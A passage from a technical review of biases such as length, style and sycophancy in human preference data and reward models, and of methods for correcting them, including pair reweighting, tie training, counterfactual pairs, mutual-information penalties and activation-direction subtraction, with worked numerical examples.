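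The gap of 0.32 in the first example could measure how much the extra length is worth to a reader or how much the raters overrate it, and an auditor can't tell which from the labels alone. By calling the pairs equal in content, the reviewers treated the gap as overrating, because they assumed that length without new content is worth nothing. That assumption may be wrong for a learner who benefits from seeing the same step explained twice.

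Every audit involves a decision like this, and different researchers leave it to different people. Findeis and colleagues chose the suspicious rules by hand, and the wording of a rule can already imply that an answer is flawed. The language model treated the rule about an "overly lengthy" answer as relevant to 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs, so it was probably marking the longer answer, whether or not that answer was too long.

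Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and then check its verdicts themselves. They expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and well aligned. But their 17 candidates include suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, and explaining technical terms in brackets. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take nearly the opposite view of such referrals in conversations about loss or crisis. They expect strained raters to produce a pattern that includes too few of them. Both judgements might be right because the situations differ, but an auditor who applied either one everywhere would mislabel good answers.

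Asking the raters to decide has problems too, because their answers can depend on how they frame the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives an example from PRISM in which a user asks whether Kanye is a good role model and the assistant declines to take a strong position. Equivalent answers got scores of 87 and 54. One rater could reasonably see such an answer as balanced and another as evasive, and the paper recommends eliciting these preferences more carefully before training on them. The votes on LMArena are less ambiguous. Movva and colleagues found that voters often chose unsafe answers over refusals and call these labels misaligned, although the votes presumably reflect what the voters wanted.

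Movva and colleagues suggest that developers identify the preferences on which people differ and decide which are safe to personalise. A user could then choose paragraphs over lists without getting an assistant that echoes their politics. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whose preferences, and in what state, should define the training target, and suggest clinical practice or considered reflection as possible standards for emotional support. Neither approach removes the disagreement, since a grieving user may want comfort that a clinician would advise against.

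## How can preference data be corrected?

If an audit finds that raters overrate long answers and the developers decide that length shouldn't count, they can change the data before training. They can drop or reweight existing pairs, add artificial pairs that work against the bias, add pairs labeled as ties, or collect new comparisons under better conditions. Each method requires the developers to know something in advance, such as which feature is spurious or which answers are equally good.

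### Balancing by length

The simplest correction for length bias requires only word counts. If the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 pairs, developers can delete 200 of those 600, so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. They can instead keep every pair and multiply its loss by a weight, here 0.83 for pairs that the longer answer won and 1.25 for the rest.

Reweighting the pairs until the longer answer wins exactly half of the comparisons overcorrects when longer answers are also better on average. In the earlier example, the longer answer wins 51.5% of comparisons and is usually the better one, and the reward model gives quality a weight of 0.067 and length a weight of 0.027. Reweighting subtracts ln(0.515 / 0.485), or 0.060, from the weight on length and leaves the weight on quality unchanged. The weight on length becomes −0.033, so the reward model now penalises long answers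 slightly more than it used to favour them. Reweighting until the longer answer won 50.8% of comparisons would bring that weight to zero, but calculating that figure requires knowing which answers are better.

This may be how the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came to mark down padded maths answers.

Deleting pairs also does little if the bias is spread thinly over the whole dataset, as sycophancy seemed to be in the OLMo 3 data.

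### Reweighting pairs by their effect on the reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) weights each pair by its effect on the bias of a trained reward model, so the weights don't have to depend on a visible feature like length.

RM-Bench measures the bias with test questions whose right and wrong answers each come in short, detailed, and detailed Markdown-formatted versions. In the Easy pairs the right answer has the richer style, in the Normal pairs the styles match, and in the Hard pairs the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones. The starting reward model had 9 billion parameters and was trained on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork data. It ranked 87.6% of the Easy pairs correctly but only 42.4% of the Hard ones.

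Wang and colleagues then sample many slightly different versions of this reward model, using a noisy form of training that stays close to the original parameters. For each version, they record the loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split. If the versions that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on the Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The pair's susceptibility measures this effect and is defined as the covariance between the two losses, with its sign reversed.

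Next, they set a target of raising the Easy loss by two units, lowering the Normal loss by one and lowering the Hard loss by two. They solve for the smallest change in the weights that would achieve this if the effects of the pairs added up. Some weights come out negative, and for those pairs they swap the winner and the loser and use the weight's absolute value. Finally, they train a new reward model on the weighted pairs. They call this procedure patterning.

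The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The last row uses a finer target with fifteen losses, one for each split within each of five kinds of prompt.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

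With the three-loss target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. Removing a style bias should lower accuracy somewhat on Easy pairs, because style had been helping there. On chat prompts the gap between the two splits closed, with 65.5% on Easy pairs and 65.9% on Hard ones, but on coding prompts accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points on either split.

Pairs in which the longer answer won tended to get lower weights, but the correlation was only −0.23. As a control, Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by length alone, with weights on the same scale. This overcorrected for length, leaving the reward model more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and it reduced accuracy on RewardBench2 far more than the first weighting did.

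The three-loss target also cut Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on prompts that sound unsafe but deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. These pairs favour length, but they also teach a reward model not to refuse needlessly, and patterning had lowered their average weight to 0.27. Setting their weights back to 1 undid about two thirds of the damage and kept the whole gain on Hard pairs.

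The fifteen-loss target mostly avoided this side effect, but it reversed the recorded choice in 18.1% of pairs (about 13,500). Raters presumably had good reasons for some of those choices, and accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by 4.3 points.

Patterning doesn't require developers to say which feature is spurious, but it does require a benchmark that separates the bias from correctness. RM-Bench supplied both the target for the weights and the main measure of success, so the gain on Hard pairs partly reflects fitting to the test. RewardBench2 is a more independent check, although the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings, and accuracy on it fell for both targets. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but the weights can be reused. Those computed for the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger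 one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model.

### Adding mismatched pairs

Developers can also leave the old pairs alone and add new ones in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the winner. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, build such pairs out of answers to other prompts. (RRM stands for robust reward model.)

One method combines each prompt's two answers with the two answers to each of two other prompts, picked at random. This gives fourteen new pairs. Eight of them compare an answer to the prompt with an answer to another prompt, and the relevant answer wins, even if it lost its original comparison. The other six contain two irrelevant answers and count as ties. An irrelevant answer loses to a relevant one even if it is long, well formatted and confident, and developers don't have to name or measure any of these features.

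Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model anything, so Liu and colleagues sampled half of them and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training data grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The longer answer won in about 60% of the original pairs and in much closer to half of the enlarged data.

Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, with the largest gain on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%). Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers also used both reward models to label data for training a policy. The policy trained with the corrected model wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5% instead of 33.5%. The ties contributed little, since the win rate was 51.7% without them.

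The method can't correct a bias that depends on the prompt. An answer that flatters one user's opinion of modern art doesn't flatter someone who asked about tax, so the mismatched pairs contain no examples in which a sycophantic answer loses. A reward model could also learn to reject irrelevant answers but still prefer longer ones among the relevant answers, because the raters' original picks are still in the data. The shorter answers suggest that this didn't happen much.

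### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues target one named feature at a time. They take Skywork pairs in which neither answer has the feature, such as jargon, and ask GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They label the original winner as better than the rewritten loser. They then continue training existing reward models on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

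The reward models disagreed with most of the raters in 39.4% of test pairs before the correction and 32.5% after it. The improvement was 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

Disagreement rose for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the new pairs widened the gap. This is a failure only if reward models should match people's liking for flattery.

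Overcorrection is a general risk with this method because the feature is on the losing side of every new pair. Suppose developers add pairs to the worked example in which a better, shorter answer beats a worse, longer one. Seven such pairs for every 1,000 ordinary comparisons reduce the weight on length from 0.027 to zero. Thirty reduce it to −0.078, a bias almost three times as large in the opposite direction. Developers therefore have to measure a bias before choosing how many pairs to add.

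The rewriting may introduce its own bias. In the new pairs, GPT-4o's edits appear only in the losing answers, so a reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers that show signs of such editing.

According to Wang and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) also train on synthetic counterfactual pairs but try not to specify the spurious feature in advance. Srivastava and colleagues did not test their method on RM-Bench, so its effect on length and formatting is hard to compare with patterning's.

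### Adding ties

Moya and colleagues proved that more data from the same source doesn't remove a spurious weight. They propose adding pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and choosing each winner at random. This method, which they call tie training, tends to overcorrect less and requires no change to the loss.

The two pencil answers are a tie, since one is only a padded version of the other. Suppose a reward model scores the padded answer one point higher. The loss is 0.31 if the coin flip picks the padded answer and 1.31 if it picks the short one, for an average of 0.81. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 either way, which is the lowest possible average. Training on the tie therefore pushes the gap toward zero but not past it.

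Ties between equally good answers don't shrink the weight on quality, because changing that weight moves both scores by the same amount and leaves the loss on the tie unchanged. Moya and colleagues describe this as ties adding curvature only along spurious directions, where curvature means how sharply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. Random label flips on ordinary pairs shrink the weight on quality as well as the spurious weights.

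In the worked example, the weights solve Σθ = (2/β)μ. Ties with random winners pull equally in both directions, so they add nothing to μ, the average difference between winners and losers. In Σ they raise only the entry for length. If there is one tie for every ordinary comparison, that entry goes from 1 to 2:

θ_quality + 0.5 · θ_length = 0.08
0.5 · θ_quality + 2 · θ_length = 0.06

The weight on length falls from 0.027 to 0.011, and the weight on quality rises from 0.067 to 0.074.

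| Ties per ordinary comparison | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| 1/4 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.005 |

As developers add more ties, the weight on length approaches zero but never becomes negative. The weight on quality rises because the reward model now attributes to quality some wins that it used to attribute to length. Ties between answers that differ more in length have a larger effect. Doubling the difference makes each tie count four times as much, so one tie for every four comparisons has the same effect as one tie per comparison does in the table.

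These numbers come from the simplified theory, but the method also worked on a small neural network and a language model. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, the network's accuracy on pairs where the correlation was reversed rose from about 25% to about 70%. The improvement appeared only with large training sets, because with few examples most of the error comes from the small sample.

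For the language model that chose between hotels, ties helped most when the irrelevant details became misleading:

| Test pairs | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation as in training | 92% | 92% |
| No correlation | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed correlation | 64% | 87% |

Ties between hotels that differed little in the irrelevant details raised accuracy on the reversed pairs only to 77%. Oddly, the model with ties did better on reversed pairs than on uncorrelated ones. If it relied on the details, in either direction, its accuracy on the uncorrelated pairs would fall between those on the other two kinds, so the uncorrelated pairs may have been harder.

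Pairs of approximately equal quality were enough as ties in these experiments. But the researchers had invented the hotels and knew which details were irrelevant. For real answers, they suggest creating ties by rewriting an answer to vary its length, style or formatting while preserving its content, or by pairing answers across prompts as Liu and colleagues did. Varied ties would also reduce the weight on spurious features that nobody has identified, if the tied answers happen to differ in them.

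### Choosing which ties to use

In the follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues reduce the number of ties that training needs. If a model already scores two tied answers equally, training on them changes nothing. They therefore train a model on the ordinary comparisons first, use it to score every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps between the two scores. They prove that, among rules that use only these gaps, this one gives the largest expected reduction in spurious reliance if the differences between tied answers follow a certain normal distribution and the ties have a small total weight.

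They fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons, plus some ties from a pool of 2,000. One task was a version of the hotel choice. In the other, the better answer was always the safe one, and the researchers inserted emojis so that it usually had more of them. They then tested the model on pairs with these correlations reversed. With 500 ties chosen by gap, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. It took more than 750 random ties to match 300 ties chosen by gap on hotels and 500 on emojis.

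The correction reduces accuracy when the spurious feature still predicts the winner. On the emoji task, accuracy on pairs like the training data fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with all 2,000 ties. It also matters when developers add the ties. On hotels with the reversed correlation, a new model trained on the comparisons and ties together reached 95.3% accuracy, while a model that had already learned from the comparisons and then continued training with the ties added reached only 80.2%. That model's average squared gap between equally good hotels rose from 27.38 to 32.75, whereas the new model's was 0.48.

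Choosing ties by their gaps could backfire on real preference data. In these experiments, the researchers built every tie from equally good answers, so a large gap had to come from a spurious feature. In a pool of real answers, some supposed ties would contain one answer that is better. A good model would give those pairs large gaps, so the rule would select them, and training would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. The researchers acknowledge that they assume a ready pool of ties and don't address how to build a reliable one.

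### Who can tell that two answers are equal?

The main objection to tie training is that whoever judges which answers are equally good may have the same bias as the labels. Suppose the reviewers who choose the ties overrate length, so that whenever they call two answers equal, the longer one is actually 0.3 of a step worse in quality. In the worked example, one such tie per comparison lowers the weight on length only to 0.023, instead of 0.011. Even unlimited ties of this kind would lower it only to 0.021, because the reward model would learn from them how much quality the reviewers trade for length.

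Proponents of tie training accept that ties can't take a reward model beyond the best judgement available, but ties can bring it closer to that judgement. Developers often can't have every pair read carefully, but they might manage it for a few hundred ties. If a confident tone impresses hasty raters but not careful reviewers, the reviewers' ties will include pairs in which a confident answer and a hesitant one are equally good. Training on those ties will reduce the weight the reward model gives to confidence. The gain is smaller if the reviewers share most of the raters' tastes.

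Developers could instead ask the reviewers to pick a winner in these close pairs. That is riskier than deciding by coin flip, because a reviewer with even a slight preference for longer answers would usually pick the longer one.

### Collecting better comparisons

Developers who can afford new comparisons may be able to prevent some biases instead of correcting them. They could, for example, follow Bharadwaj and colleagues, who accepted only raters who had an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier tasks and had passed a test for AI work. The researchers told raters to attend to the content and formatting of the answers, and let them call a pair a tie.

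These raters chose the longer answer much less often than the raters behind open preference datasets, but their longer answers were deliberately padded with empty text, so it isn't clear how much the conditions helped. A fair test would show the same pairs to two groups of raters, one working under ordinary conditions and the other under improved ones. With 2,000 independent judgements in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall in the preference for longer answers from 58% to 53%.

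Expert raters seem to help a little, judging by the somewhat weaker preference for verbose answers among the experts in the MultiPref data.

Even when a rubric puts correctness first, raters can still favour longer answers in pairs where correctness doesn't decide between them. Raters could instead mark those pairs as ties, which would give developers ties to train on at no extra cost. Some datasets exclude close pairs instead. The creators of the one that Liu and colleagues used had deleted pairs with similar scores because they thought raters were more likely to have mislabelled them. This removes noise, but also the pairs needed for training on ties.

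The choice of models that write the answers may matter as much as the choice of raters. In part of the Skywork data, a model trained to follow instructions wrote the winning answers and a plain pretrained model wrote the losing ones. The OLMo 3 data that made models more sycophantic had a similar design. Using one model for both answers in a pair would stop the writer's identity from predicting the winner, but the answers might be too alike for a reward model to learn much from them. A compromise is to use many models and have each win and lose about equally often, though a judge who consistently prefers one model's answers will upset this balance.

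Developers can also collect comparisons to counter a bias. The Skywork data include a set of pairs called OffsetBias, built to reduce style bias. Wang and colleagues found that giving these pairs more weight would, as hoped, raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, on average, for every kind of prompt except coding. But the reward model OffsetBias-RM, trained further on data of this kind, ended up with a stronger preference for lists.

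## Can a bias be removed from the reward model instead?

A team that uses an open dataset usually can't send the pairs back to the raters, but it can add a penalty to the training loss that discourages the reward model from using a feature. A team that downloads a finished reward model may not have the data at all, but it can subtract the feature from the model's activations. Both methods leave every pair and label unchanged, so they avoid one drawback of reweighting, which in the Skywork data weakened the pairs that teach a reward model to penalize needless refusals. Developers still have to decide which feature the reward model should ignore.

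### Penalising a feature during training

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a penalty called DIR and contrasts it with two methods from 2024. ODIN, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, penalises the correlation between reward and length. Correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though length determines the score. InfoRM, by Miao and colleagues, targets no particular feature and instead compresses the reward model's activations so that they keep little beyond what helps to predict the raters' picks. Length often helps to predict those picks, so the compression need not discard it.

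DIR targets a chosen feature and penalises any kind of dependence on it. It measures dependence with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, which is zero only if the two are unrelated. The objective to maximise is

I(pick; prompt and answers) − λ · I(pick; b)

Here "pick" is the reward model's prediction of the preferred answer, b is a label for the feature, such as whether the winner is the longer answer, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Neither term is practical to calculate for a large network, so Li and colleagues use bounds. Minimising the usual Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first term, so that part of training stays the same. For the second term they add a small classifier and repeat four steps for each batch of pairs:

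1. Run both answers through the reward model and subtract the loser's activations from the winner's. Call the difference Δh.
2. Train the classifier to predict b from Δh.
3. Use the classifier to estimate how much Δh reveals about b.
4. Update the reward model to lower the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times that estimate.

The estimate in step 3 is the average over the B pairs in the batch of

log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − (1/B) · Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ)

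where q is the probability that the classifier gives to a label. The first part measures how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label, and the second how well the same prediction would fit labels from the whole batch. (The paper prints the loss with the opposite sign, which would reward the model for keeping the information and is presumably a slip.) Suppose that the longer answer wins half the pairs, and that the classifier gives 90% to one label each time and is right nine times out of ten. The estimate is then 0.88, against a true mutual information of 0.37, so it is a rather loose upper bound. If the activations reveal nothing about length, the classifier can do no better than 50% and the estimate is zero.

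### What the penalty achieved

For the length test, Li and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 Skywork pairs, in which winners are shorter than losers on average (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). The ordinary reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.533 on RM-Bench. This fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that the labels in Skywork data did not explain the reward models' length bias.

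DIR lowered the correlation only to 0.468. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, because some prompts need longer answers than others. A clearer measure is the accuracy gap between RM-Bench's Easy pairs, where style favors the better answer, and its Hard pairs, where style favors the worse one. With λ = 1, accuracy was 88.9% on Easy pairs and 47.9% on Hard ones. With λ = 10, it was 74.9% and 64.4%, so the gap shrank from 41 points to 10.5. But the stronger penalty also reduced accuracy on RewardBench, and Li and colleagues used λ = 1 for their main results, so those results come from a reward model that still relies heavily on style.

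Policies trained on this reward model did improve. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting policy, answers averaged 679 tokens instead of the baseline's 754, and a language model judge preferred them over the baseline's answers 54.3% of the time. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks increased from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three quarters of the gain came from a single trivia benchmark, which rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, while the other eight gained 0.9 points on average. A flat penalty of 0.001 per token, which needs no new reward model, lowered the nine-benchmark average by 1.5 points.

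The sycophancy test used a planted phrase. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of the HelpSteer3 pairs, more often to the winner than to the loser. They then tested the reward models on clean pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to every losing answer. When 80% of the training data contained the phrase, and the winner had it 70% of the time, the results were:

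| Reward model | Clean test pairs | Phrase added to the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| DIR | 87.2% | 86.2% |

DIR nearly removed the reward model's dependence on the phrase here, but not in every setting. When the phrase was usually in the losing answer during training, adding it to losing answers in the test raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 8.4 points and DIR's by 4.2. A model that ignored the phrase would have gained nothing. The test is also easy, because the phrase is always the same and the researchers knew which answers contained it. To apply DIR to real sycophancy, someone would have to label the sycophantic answers, many of which don't contain a stock phrase.

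Developers can add one penalty per feature, each with its own classifier. Penalising length and sycophancy together made both biases smaller than in the ordinary model, but larger than when each was penalised alone. When the phrase was in 40% of the data, accuracy with the phrase added to the losing responses was 82.6% for the ordinary model, 88.6% with the sycophancy penalty alone and 84.4% with both penalties.

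Li and colleagues also planted a formatting bias, using a small number of pairs in which text with bold or a list was preferred to the same text without it. The ordinary reward model then chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, while DIR chose them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time. Deleting the planted pairs removed the bias about as well as DIR did, but accuracy in the four categories of RewardBench was 4 to 8 points lower than the ordinary model's. The deleted pairs compared two versions of the same text, so it is hard to see what useful information was lost. Accuracy may vary a lot between training runs, and if so, small differences between the methods mean little.

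### Several features at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise a whole list of features together. (They call their method PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the dataset of that name.) They measure length and variety of vocabulary by simple rules, and ask GPT-4o to rate answers from 0 to 10 for others, such as sycophancy. The loss for a pair is roughly

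−log sigmoid(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)²

where Φⱼ is the j-th feature, and K is close to 1 if the two answers have similar features and close to 0 if they differ a lot. Subtracting λ₁K makes the reward model separate similar answers by a wider margin, so training puts more emphasis on pairs where the listed features can't explain the raters' choice. The effect must be slight, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. For two answers with equal scores, it strengthens the training pull from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The last term, which penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each feature, resembles ODIN's penalty and probably matters more.

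The list of features is open to question because it includes creativity and helpfulness. A reward that doesn't correlate with helpfulness would leave out much of what raters are supposed to judge.

On RewardBench, the corrected model scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best of the earlier methods. Ye and colleagues also report that its rewards on RM-Bench were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy. Yet it got 90.6% of RM-Bench's Easy pairs right and only 46.9% of the Hard ones. An ordinary Skywork reward model had a similar gap, about 44 points, in the same comparison. Removing the overall correlation evidently didn't stop style from determining the result of many individual comparisons. The model may have relied on formatting instead of length, or opposite biases on different kinds of prompt may have cancelled out in the correlation.

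### Rewarding what belongs to the prompt

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer as the sum of two parts, one that comes from the intention behind the prompt and one that is unrelated to the prompt, such as padding or a flattering tone. Its method, CARP, tries to strengthen the effect of the first part on the reward, without listing any spurious features.

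They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. A sparse autoencoder turned each answer into a list of features, and a linear decoder learned to reconstruct an embedding of the prompt from those features. Four answers to one prompt share its subject but differ in style, so the decoder learns to ignore style. The squared reconstruction error is low when an answer reflects its prompt well. The error was lower for a human-preferred answer than for a longer or more sycophantic rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases. But it distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones no better than chance, so it measures something other than the raters' taste.

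The reward model then trains with the loss

−log sigmoid((r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) + k · (s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)))

Lu and colleagues show that the result is the ordinary reward minus k·s. The correction therefore leaves any existing bonus for length in place and adds a bonus for reflecting the prompt, which has to outweigh the length bonus.

One test paired a longer and a shorter version of each answer. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model favoured the same length in about 75% of pairs, while the corrected model chose each length almost equally often. When both answers were long but one drifted off topic, the corrected model preferred the one on topic 64.2% of the time, against 50.0% for the ordinary model. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

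The correction reduced accuracy on safety because the decoder treats refusals as off-topic. Even after Lu and colleagues switched the correction off for pairs in which the preferred answer had a much higher error, about 7% of the data, accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in this model and from 83.2% to 79.1% in a smaller one. An answer that accepts a user's false claim reflects the prompt closely, so I don't expect CARP to do much against that kind of sycophancy.

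### Subtracting a direction after training

Developers can apply what Fein and colleagues call mechanistic reward shaping to a finished reward model. The method requires examples of the bias and access to the model's activations, but no further training. For length bias, the examples are the padded and short correct answers to maths questions.

First, run every answer through the reward model and record h, the activations of the last layer before the score, at the answer's final token. Next, average h over the padded answers and over the short ones, subtract the second average from the first, and divide the result by its own length. This gives a direction p of length 1. Finally, whenever the reward model scores an answer, replace h with

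h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

where p · h measures how far the activations extend along p. With α = 1, which Fein and colleagues use for length, the formula removes that component completely.

Suppose the pencil answers had only two activations each, (5, 2.5) for the padded answer and (1, −0.5) for the short one, and that the final layer multiplies them by 0.4 and −0.2 and adds the results. The scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference between the answers is (4, 3), so p is (0.8, 0.6). The component along p is 5.5 for the padded answer and 0.5 for the short one. Subtracting these components leaves both answers with activations (0.6, −0.8) and a score of 0.4.

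The next table shows how many points more accurate each reward model was when the right answer was short than when it was padded. A negative number means the model was more accurate when the right answer was padded.

| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −34.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 25.0 | 6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 5.5 |

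The same operation reduced both DeBERTa's preference for padding and the newer models' aversion to it. A fixed length penalty can't correct both. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa ended up slightly below chance on both kinds of answer because it had relied only on length.

The length correction reduced general accuracy only slightly, with the mean on RewardBench2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest losses were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues call the corrected models non-inferior, but their test allows a loss of up to 5 points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

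They also tested the method on best-of-64 selection for open-ended prompts, building a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts. On other prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a comparison that adjusts for length, answers chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it slightly more than half the time for four reward models, but only 46.2% of the time for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The longest answers to an open question may also be the most informative, so this direction could contain some quality as well as length. Some of the same researchers later re-tested the correction.

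For hedging, the method removed the preference for confidence, and the score then reflected the model's own uncertainty instead of simply favoring doubt. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a right answer on nearly all exam questions. Afterward, it did so on 65.4% of the questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% of those it got wrong.

Removing too much of the bias can destroy the reward model's information about correctness. In the test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels, the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at a removal strength of α = 1, but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. Skywork-Llama-8B was better calibrated to begin with, and α = 1 cut its correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

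### Why one direction works for length but not for sycophancy

Padding changes the reward model's activations in much the same way whatever the question, so one direction captures most of the change, as Fein and colleagues' classifier test had indicated. Removing that direction also takes away nothing the reward model needs on these maths questions, because padding never makes a wrong answer right.

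Agreement with the user is different because it is sometimes useful. Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 to the score of any answer that the user suggested. On one question, the model would otherwise score the right answer 0.5 higher, but the user suggests the wrong one, so the bonus makes the model prefer it. On another, the model would otherwise score the wrong answer 0.5 higher, but the user suggests the right one, so the bonus corrects the mistake. Removing the bonus fixes the first question but brings back the mistake on the second. Keeping it only where it helps would require a way to tell when the user is right, which the model lacks on the second question.

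On the mixed reasoning tasks, the bias correction made all three Skywork models accept fewer wrong guesses but also fewer helpful corrections. On maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong guesses rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its acceptance of helpful corrections fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Fein and colleagues found no setting of this kind that reduced harmful agreement without a similar drawback.

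A better correction would make the weight of the user's opinion depend on the reward model's confidence in its own answer. That requires combining two signals, whereas subtracting one direction can only reduce the weight everywhere.

### Invariance penalties and a new last layer

Ramé and colleagues suggest two remedies for biases that averaging leaves in place. One is an invariance penalty, which discourages a model from relying on relationships that change between groups of data. Standard versions require information about which spurious features each example has, and Ye and colleagues point out that preference data seldom include this. They try to adapt the idea to reward models by treating a change of length or tone as a transformation that should leave the reward unchanged. Another attempt, *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), penalises differences between the distributions of winning and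 losing answers. Li and colleagues warn that this can push together the scores of answers that really do differ.

The other remedy is to retrain only the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested this on image and text classifiers by training a network in the ordinary way, keeping the features it had learned, and fitting a new final layer on a small dataset chosen to break the spurious correlation. This matched the best methods of the time, which suggests that ordinary training had learned the core features but weighted them badly. The experiments didn't include reward models, so they are only indirect evidence for preference data.

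Fein and colleagues' correction is closely related to retraining the last layer, but it changes the weights by a formula instead of fitting them to new comparisons. If the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, removing the activations' component along p gives the same scores as replacing w with w − (w · p)p. In the pencil example, the weights change from (0.4, −0.2) to (0.24, −0.32).

Which new comparisons are needed depends on the source of the bias. The simplified theory of Moya and colleagues keeps the features fixed, so it applies directly to last-layer retraining. In the example with weights of 0.067 on quality and 0.027 on length, the better answer was also the longer one in 75% of pairs. Suppose developers retrain on pairs from the same raters in which the better answer is longer only half the time. The weight on length stays at 0.027, because it came from the raters' own preference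 for length. If instead the raters ignored length, and the model used it only because its measure of quality was faulty, the same retraining would cut the weight on length from 0.017 to zero. Balancing the pairs is therefore enough to remove the second kind of bias, but removing the first also requires better labels or ties.

Either remedy could be combined with averaging, and in principle the two should complement each other, since a correction lowers the shared bias b and averaging lowers the errors that differ between models. However, Ye and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues each report results for their corrections on single reward models, and Lu and colleagues left WARM out of their comparison because it requires training several.

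WARM might even magnify the benefit, because in its toy model weight averaging favours the features that most runs learn. Suppose 70% of runs learn quality, 20% learn some piece of noise, and a penalty reduces the share that learn length from 100% to 30%. The penalty then cuts length's share of the reward from 53% to 25% in an ensemble, and from 65% to 15% after weight averaging. This assumes that the penalty stops some runs from learning length at all. If it only weakens length by the same amount in every run, weight averaging will not reduce it further.

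Correcting length bias after training is also simpler with WARM, because the averaged model needs only one length direction, while each member of an ordinary ensemble may represent length differently and need its own.

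## How can one tell whether a correction worked?

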